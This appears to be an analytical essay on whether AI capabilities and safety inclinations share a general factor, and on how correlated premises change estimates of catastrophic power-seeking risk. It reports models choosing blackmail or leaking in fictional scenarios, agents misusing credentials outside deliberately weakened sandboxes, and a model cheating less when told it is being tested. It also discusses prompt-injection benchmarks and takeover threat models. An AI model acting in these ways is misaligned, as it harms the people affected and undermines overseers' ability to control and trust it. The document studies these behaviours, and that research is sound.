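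Sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI are more relevant, because they measure what models do. More capable models tended to behave worse on both. With 26 models, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations with capability are roughly −0.84 to −0.38 for sycophancy and −0.74 to −0.14 for MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues call the MACHIAVELLI correlation low, although its magnitude is above their 0.40 cutoff for a low correlation. They also note that MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so it can be strong even when the best and worst models behave almost identically.

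### How skill affects tests of inclination

In many safety tests, a model has to try to do something harmful and also succeed:

chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose a weak model attempts 60% of harmful tasks and completes 20% of those, so it does harm in 12% of cases. A stronger model attempts only 30% but completes 90% of those, so it does harm in 27%. The stronger model looks more than twice as dangerous, even though it attempts half as many harmful tasks.

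This could explain part of the negative correlations. A model must detect which answer the user prefers before it can repeat it, and some jailbreaks may be too complicated for a weak model to follow.

Skill can also make capable models look safer. Some questions in the bias benchmark BBQ give enough information to answer, while others are ambiguous and the right response is to say that the answer can't be determined. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the answerable questions and −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous ones. The answerable questions seem to test reading comprehension more than prejudice.

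Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias across 53 models. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers publish when they release a commercial model.

The study covered 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept, which is what a general factor would produce. Safety benchmarks often correlated weakly even when they were meant to measure the same thing. This may be because models have many separate inclinations, or because researchers define and measure the same inclination in incompatible ways. In some cases, two benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than two benchmarks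 about the same concept.

### Four tests of agent safety

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four of them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge shows the model records of what an agent did and asks whether each one is unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant an attacker's instructions in material that the model reads while working, and check whether it follows them.
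- AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.

R-Judge mainly tests skill. Its balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The official R-Judge score is flawed because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

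Only five models completed AgentDojo, but 18 had results on all three other tests, and their rankings differed from test to test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge and the second worst at resisting planted instructions. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

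To look for a common factor, Wang and colleagues ran a PCA on the models' ranks in five tests: the three safety benchmarks, MMLU and the science test GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 40.8% of the variance. Its eigenvalue of 2.04 was below the threshold of 2.18 from shuffled data, so parallel analysis kept no factors.

The first component fell just short of the threshold when calculated from ranks, but exceeded it when calculated from the original scores, where it explained 48.7% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 2.44). Even then, AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction from the other four tests, so the component could not have been a common safety factor.

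Eighteen models are too few to rule out a weak safety factor, but a factor as strong as the one in capability benchmarks should have been visible. If the five tests had correlated with one another at 0.7, the first eigenvalue would have been about 3.8 (1 + 4 × 0.7). Noise from the choice of questions can't explain the disagreement between the tests, because each safety benchmark gave nearly the same ranking when the researchers resampled its questions.

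### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between safety scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm. Early in the project, when only seven models had scores on both tests, the correlation was −0.64. Models that were better at recognising harmless records tended to complete more harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

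With only seven models, such a pattern could easily arise by chance. Two unrelated rankings of seven models will have a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger.

Small samples can also be unrepresentative. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records correlated with MMLU at 0.85, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. With 20 models the correlation was only 0.16, so the first nine were probably an unusual selection.

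Even with 18 models, the correlation is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to 0.48, and removing one developer's models can shift the estimate to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. The larger sample shows there was no good evidence of a trade-off, but it can't show that the two scores are unrelated.

### Blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios

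A separate test in the same audit is the most relevant to the risk argument. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1% of its decisions and Mistral Large in 85%.

Among 21 models, those with higher scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond tended to behave less safely (a correlation of −0.44 with safety) and to succeed more often at ordinary customer-service tasks (+0.60). Taken alone, these correlations suggest that more capable models are more useful but also more likely to do harm.

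The association became much weaker when Wang and colleagues added newer models. Among all 40 models, it was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.22. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. The interval for the original 21 had also included zero, so there may never have been a real relationship.

The correlation remains weak after correcting for measurement noise. The blackmail and leaking halves of the test agreed only moderately, which implies a reliability of about 0.70 for the combined score. Correcting for this with the formula used earlier for awareness tests changes the correlation from −0.16 to about −0.19.

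The relationship also differed between developers. In this table, a positive correlation means that a developer's more capable models behaved more safely:

| Developer | Models | Blackmail and leaking | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

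Any single row is weak evidence, because with four models, two unrelated rankings will exactly match or reverse each other one time in 12. But the developer clearly mattered. After adjustment for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks. Knowledge accounted for about 3% and 12%, the squares of its correlations with the two rankings (−0.16 and 0.34). Among three models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini chose blackmail or leaking in 1% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V3 in 81%.

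### Other comparisons of capability and safety

Several other benchmarks also show little connection between risky behaviour and general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined agents are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. The correlation between models' safety on this test and their Chatbot Arena ratings was about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the most inclined to act dangerously. Claude 4 Sonnet also rated highly, but it was much safer than most models rated above it.

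*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests 15 newer models on scenarios about human rights and scores capability and harm avoidance separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 and 0.11 points. The differences in harm avoidance are small, but each pair of models comes from a single developer, so differences between companies can't explain them.

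*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a larger correlation. Across the 100 combinations, attacks on a model succeeded less often where its general knowledge score was higher (r = −0.47). When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03, so a model that was unusually knowledgeable in a particular language was no more resistant to attacks in that language.

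That calculation can't show whether more capable models are safer overall, because subtracting each model's average also removes the differences in capability between models. Only ten models are available for that comparison, and testing each one in more languages doesn't increase that number.

### The change in Claude's sandbox behaviour

Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agents can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened some sandboxes and left useful files or login credentials outside them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used these files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and another recent model, Opus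 5.5, in 3.3%.

Capability rose while this rate fell. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the known software security flaws in a test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was probably better than Mythos 5 at escaping a weak sandbox, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the lower rate.

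Later in November 2026, Anthropic published more detailed results from Siren, its benchmark for this behaviour. Siren gives models routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures from more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also reports this last range. These rates are lower than the 39% and 3.1% above, probably because they exclude uses that a model had some reason to think were allowed.

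The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found there.

Anthropic has not established the cause, but 杨 reports that its researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped, both through examples that the models imitate and through reinforcement learning.

The other explanation is that Mythos 5.2 behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. It voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) supports this explanation. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. On a task with a tempting way to cheat, it cheated in 34% of attempts. When it was told at the start of the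 prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing lowered its rate only from 57% to 53%.

Peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, and the model exploited them. The model may have learnt to avoid obvious traps more than to avoid cheating. Peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

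If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to use outside material as Mythos 5, but never did so when it suspected a test, it would have to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate from 39% down to 3.1%. In the Anthropic audits that cheema discusses, awareness of a test affected a choice in 43% of transcripts. Suspicion in 43% of scenarios would have lowered the rate only to about 22%. But the audits used different scenarios, and a sandbox with an obvious hole and credentials just outside it might arouse more suspicion.

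Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5.5 gives better evidence of the effect of training. Their shares in the awareness audits were almost the same, at 35% and 36%, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources in 12.7% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in at most 1.6%, so a difference in suspicion is unlikely to explain most of that gap. Training probably also accounts for much of the improvement in Mythos 5.2, with suspicion adding an unknown amount.

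Anthropic also reduced the behaviour without retraining. A clear description of the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. With two further measures, a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each command, misuse by Mythos 5 fell from 25.8% to 0.1%. This shows that a model's capability alone is a poor guide to how often it will do harm. The drop may not reflect a change in the model's inclinations, because the automatic check can block bad actions that the model still attempts.

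### Whether inclinations belong in the same bundle

Models' inclinations don't even seem to correlate consistently with one another. After adjustment for knowledge, models that refused harmful tasks in AgentHarm were also much better at resisting jailbreaks (0.72), but hardly less likely to blackmail or leak (0.13). A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may be largely separate from its tendency to avoid doing harm unprompted, and the risk argument depends mostly on the second.

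The case for grouping inclinations with the correlated skills is weaker still. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was clearly negative for sycophancy, close to zero in *PropensityBench*, and positive for jailbreaks in the audit's larger sample. Its direction also varied between developers, and Anthropic's sandbox results improved greatly while capability rose. A general factor is a good reason to expect a model that is strong in mathematics to plan fairly well, but not to expect it to be more or less inclined to act against its overseers.

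The motive in the risk argument therefore needs its own probability, based on evidence about how a developer trains its models and how they behave. That evidence becomes harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. The benchmarks also measure conduct only in particular situations, and none directly measures whether a model has what Carlsmith calls beyond-episode goals. Capability could still be related to the motive he describes even if its correlation with misconduct is near zero.

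## How correlation changes the probability that all the premises hold

If three premises each have a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. A simple statistical model calculates where the chance falls in that range from the loadings of the skills behind the capability premises.

### A threshold for each premise

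Suppose that each skill is a mixture of general ability and something specific to that skill:

skillᵢ = λᵢg + √(1 − λᵢ²) × eᵢ

Here g is general ability, λᵢ is the skill's loading, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the skill. The skill, g and eᵢ each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and g and the three e's are independent. Premise i is true if the skill exceeds a threshold tᵢ, the level at which it would be good enough for the plan. A threshold of 0 gives the premise a probability of 50%. The correlation between two skills is the product of their loadings. Hardy and colleagues use the same kind of model for benchmark questions, where a language model answers correctly if a hidden quantity exceeds the question's threshold.

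When all three thresholds are 0, the probability that all the premises hold is

1/8 + (arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃) / 4π

where the r's are the three pairwise correlations and the angles are in radians. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits this formula to a 1953 paper by David. It follows from a simpler result, that two such premises both hold with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the three premises are as likely to be all true as all false. Call that probability P. The probability that all three are false is also 1, minus the three single probabilities, plus the three pair probabilities, minus P. Setting this equal to P and solving gives the formula.

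| Correlation between every pair | Loading of each skill | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.73 | 0.85 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

The correlation of 0.73 is the average that Ilić and Gignac found between ordinary benchmarks.

The 25% figure can be proved without trigonometry. At a correlation of 0.5, general ability (g) and the specific part (eᵢ) count equally, so a premise is true whenever g is greater than −eᵢ. All three premises hold when g is the largest of g, −e₁, −e₂ and −e₃. These four quantities are independent and have the same bell curve, so each has a one in four chance of being the largest. *Calculations involving the multivariate normal and multivariate t distributions* (2017) gets the same answer by numerical integration.

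The probability that all the premises hold is lower when the loadings are unequal. It is 35% for three skills with loadings of 0.9, but falls to 24% if one of the loadings is 0.3. One skill that hardly depends on general ability therefore removes about half of the increase over the 12.5% expected if the premises were independent.

The loadings guessed in the earlier sections were 0.6 for detecting tests, 0.6 for understanding other minds and 0.75 for planning. With those values, the probability that all three premises hold is 23%. Varying the first two loadings between 0.3 and 0.8, the range that fits the evidence, gives probabilities between 17% and 28%. So for premises at 50%, correlation probably multiplies the sceptic's figure by between 1.3 and 2.3.

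The factor depends heavily on how likely each premise is to begin with:

| Probability of each premise | All three, if independent | All three, at a correlation of 0.5 | All three, at a correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 90% |

Multiplying the skills' probabilities as if they were independent can underestimate the chance of all of them by a factor of 16 if someone thinks each skill is unlikely, but by only about five percentage points if they think each is very likely.

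### What happens once general ability is fixed

In this model the premises are correlated only because they all depend on g. If we know g, all that remains uncertain is the three e's, which are independent. This is the assumption of local independence, applied to premises instead of tests. For a given g, the probability of premise i is

Φ((λᵢg − tᵢ) / √(1 − λᵢ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. To find the probability that all three hold, multiply the three values at each level of g, then average over the levels, giving more weight to common ones. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025), a geometry paper, uses an integral of this form, which also works when the thresholds differ.

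For three premises with a correlation of 0.5 and thresholds of 0, the results are:

| General ability | Each premise | All three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 12.5% |
| One standard deviation above average | 84% | 60% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 98% | 93% |

The last figure in each row is the middle one cubed. The last column averages 25% over all levels of ability, the same as before. The whole difference between 12.5% and 25% comes from not knowing how capable the system is.

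Many risk arguments begin by assuming a very capable system. The general factor helps such an argument by making each premise likely. But its defender can't also raise the joint probability to account for correlation between the premises, since that would count general ability twice. A sceptic may multiply the probabilities, but must use those for a very capable system, such as 98%, rather than those for an average one. Carlsmith's figure of 25% for scheming already assumes a model somewhat better than human level, so correlation between skills gives no reason to raise it.

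An argument usually assumes a minimum level of ability rather than an exact one, but the premises are still close to independent under that assumption. Given only that general ability is at least one standard deviation above average, each premise has a 92.1% chance of holding. The probability that all three hold is 78.6%, while multiplying their individual probabilities, as if the premises were independent, gives 78.0%.

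High general ability improves a skill less when the skill has a low loading. With loadings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, a system two standard deviations above average in general ability almost certainly satisfies the first two premises but has only a 74% chance of satisfying the third. At four standard deviations, that chance is still only 90%.

Real skills may stay correlated after general ability is held fixed, as benchmark questions did in the study by Hardy and colleagues. For example, planning and understanding other minds might stay correlated if training in reasoning improves both. Multiplying the premises' probabilities would then underestimate the chance that they all hold, even for a very capable system.

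### From existing models to one future system

The correlations in earlier sections describe how existing models differ from one another. A risk argument concerns someone's uncertainty about a system that may not exist yet, which can be very different from the variation among existing models. Even a strong correlation between models would be of no use to a forecaster who knew the future system's general ability exactly.

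Suppose all three skills have the same loading λ. Let s be the forecaster's uncertainty about the system's general ability, divided by the spread of general ability among existing models. If uncertainty about the specific parts stays the same, the forecaster's beliefs about any two skills should correlate at

λ²s² / (λ²s² + 1 − λ²)

When the skills correlate at 0.5 across models, λ² is 0.5. A forecaster whose uncertainty is half the spread among existing models (s = 0.5) should use a correlation of 0.2, and one whose uncertainty is twice the spread (s = 2) should use 0.8. If each premise has a probability of 50%, the probability that all three hold is 17% with a correlation of 0.2 and 35% with a correlation of 0.8. A forecast for next year's leading model probably needs a smaller s than a forecast for 2040.

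The data are also a poor sample of possible systems. Hardy and colleagues warn that the many near-copies on the Open LLM Leaderboard give the dominant model families too much influence. A future system built by a new method might also have a different pattern of skills.

### Skills that improve together but arrive years apart

A correlation measures whether skills rise together, not whether they reach a useful level at the same time. For example, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models' time horizons at a 50% success rate. In early 2025, the horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

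A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. This agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Even if the two skills were almost perfectly correlated over time, a plan that required both would be possible only about two years after the first skill was ready.

The delay can be much longer when growth rates differ. METR estimated that self-driving improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, and at that rate closing a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years. These estimates are rough because METR had to infer many of them from overall benchmark scores and used a different method for self-driving. But the differences between domains are so large that errors of a factor of two or three wouldn't remove them. METR (2026) reports a more extreme case from outside software, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about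 two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In the threshold model, a late skill is one whose threshold is high relative to its current level. Raising its correlation with the other skills does not make it arrive sooner. The probability that all three premises will be true by a certain year depends mainly on when the slowest skill arrives.

### The least likely premise sets a ceiling

The probability that all the premises hold can't exceed that of the least likely one. Suppose two premises each have a probability of 95% and the third has 20%. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 18%. Perfect correlation raises this only to 20%. The sceptic's assumption of independence would therefore understate the probability by at most two percentage points, so studying the weak skill behind the third premise would be far more useful than measuring correlations more precisely.

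Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about jagged profiles, comparing an AI system to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts. Their example is long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A plan against overseers could fail for lack of long-term memory alone if it takes weeks. A system's poor prediction of its own success could be another such weakness, since most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested improved little at this as they became more capable.

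The probability that all the premises hold also cannot exceed the probability that a capable system has a motive to act against its overseers. Suppose the probability of that motive is 25%, whatever the system's skills. If each capability premise has a 50% chance of holding, the overall probability is 3% if the skills are independent, 6% if they correlate at 0.5 and 12.5% if they are perfectly correlated.

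### Whether a weak skill would hold up the whole plan

The probability that all the premises hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, but this limit depends on how the premises are worded. A defender of the risk argument can reply that a weak skill may improve soon, or that a system may not need it.

Some weaknesses do look temporary. METR found no domain in which progress had clearly fallen below an exponential trend. Narrow technical faults can also cause large gaps. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of computer use, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR had data on very few domains with short horizons, and says it does not know whether they will catch up or stagnate. A two-year lag in one domain is therefore weak evidence about how long a different weakness will last.

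A system may also use its strengths to work around a weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". They think workarounds for missing long-term memory will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the workarounds would be least useful for the long-term plans that the risk argument describes.

Other agents could supply the missing skill, as they may have done in the Hugging Face break-in. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows how this can work in an economic model of firms. One worker is poor at both coding and writing, so she would rank last on a test of individual ability and produce only 0.70 units alone. As a coordinator, she makes six specialists more productive, and the team of seven produces 91 units.

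But the benefit depends on the task. *Organizing Intelligence* also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%. Groups without coordination amplified earlier errors up to 17.2 times. So other agents may be better at supplying missing knowledge than at keeping a long plan from failing when each step depends on the last.

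The most important complication for the threshold model is that nobody knows the thresholds. The more careful a system's overseers are, the better it must be at detecting tests, predicting its judges and planning. Uncertainty about how careful they are therefore affects all three thresholds, which correlates the premises even when general ability is fixed.

For the system one standard deviation above average, each premise had an 84% chance of holding, and all three together had a 60% chance. If a shared uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.71 moves all three thresholds up or down together, the chance for each premise falls to 76%. Multiplying the three chances gives 44%, but the correct probability that all three hold is 55%. A defender who assumes a very capable system can therefore still appeal to correlation, as long as the correlation comes from something other than the system's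 ability.

Tests may not show where the thresholds are. A system that would be shut down after one failed deception needs to deceive successfully almost every time, not just half the time. METR says that measuring time horizons at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Carlsmith's conditional premises

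There is a way to multiply probabilities that makes no assumption about independence. Give each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, which holds exactly however strongly the premises are correlated. In the threshold model with a common correlation of 0.5, the three probabilities are 50%, 67% and 75%, which multiply to 25%. They rise because each true premise is evidence that the system has high general ability.

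Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the chain rule to estimate the chance that AI systems which seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential:

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would bring them | 65% | 65% |
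| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

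In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's first premise combines three capabilities in a single estimate, so he never multiplies separate probabilities for them. If he had given each capability 65% and treated them as independent, the first premise would have had a probability of 27% and the whole argument about 2.2%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims, includes situational awareness as a precondition. If situational awareness is added as another step, the relevant probability is the one for a system that already plans well and understands power, which should be higher than the probability for AI systems in general.

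People still have to estimate the conditional probabilities in the chain rule, and they may not adjust them enough. Carlsmith warns that it may be hard to imagine how much one's views would change if the earlier premises turned out to be true. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. After Trump had passed four stages, prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at 74%, whereas Silver's numbers implied 25%.

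A common factor would explain most of that difference. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability of passing n stages at 50% each is 1/(n + 1), by the same argument about the largest of several quantities. The chance of passing all six is then 1/7, or 14%, and the chance of passing the last two after the first four is (1/7)/(1/5), or 71%. Yudkowsky chose this example because the forecast had gone wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such forecasts are too low. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about cryonics Yudkowsky also criticised, replied that his own probabilities were already conditional. He wanted more examples of how well the method had worked before anyone called it a fallacy.

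Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how overlooking a link between safeguards changes the estimated probability of catastrophe. In the model he discusses, catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, one after another. If each failure has a conditional probability of 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. But suppose that half of the ways to oversee a powerful AI rely on other AI systems being aligned, that is, having goals compatible with ours. Those methods are useless once alignment has failed, so the chance that oversight fails rises to 75% and the probability of catastrophe to 9.4%. A further link, between oversight and a ban on AI research, raises it to 10.4%. The exact figures depend on dividing probability evenly between possibilities, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial.

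Carlsmith also worries that people avoid very high probabilities, so that adding premises tends to lower the total. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he had deliberately made his estimates consistent, and he says it does little to prevent bias. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Sampling from a range for each premise gave a narrower spread, but he notes that the sampling missed some correlations. If a common reason makes all the premises more likely than he thinks, the total could be much higher than independent sampling suggests.

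Catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two to it.

A general factor in AI capabilities most directly affects his first premise. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that 65% now looks too low. But even if that premise were certain, the product would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Greater ability could also make the fourth and fifth premises more likely, because a stronger system would be harder to stop. The rest of the estimate depends on the goals of such systems and how people respond to them.
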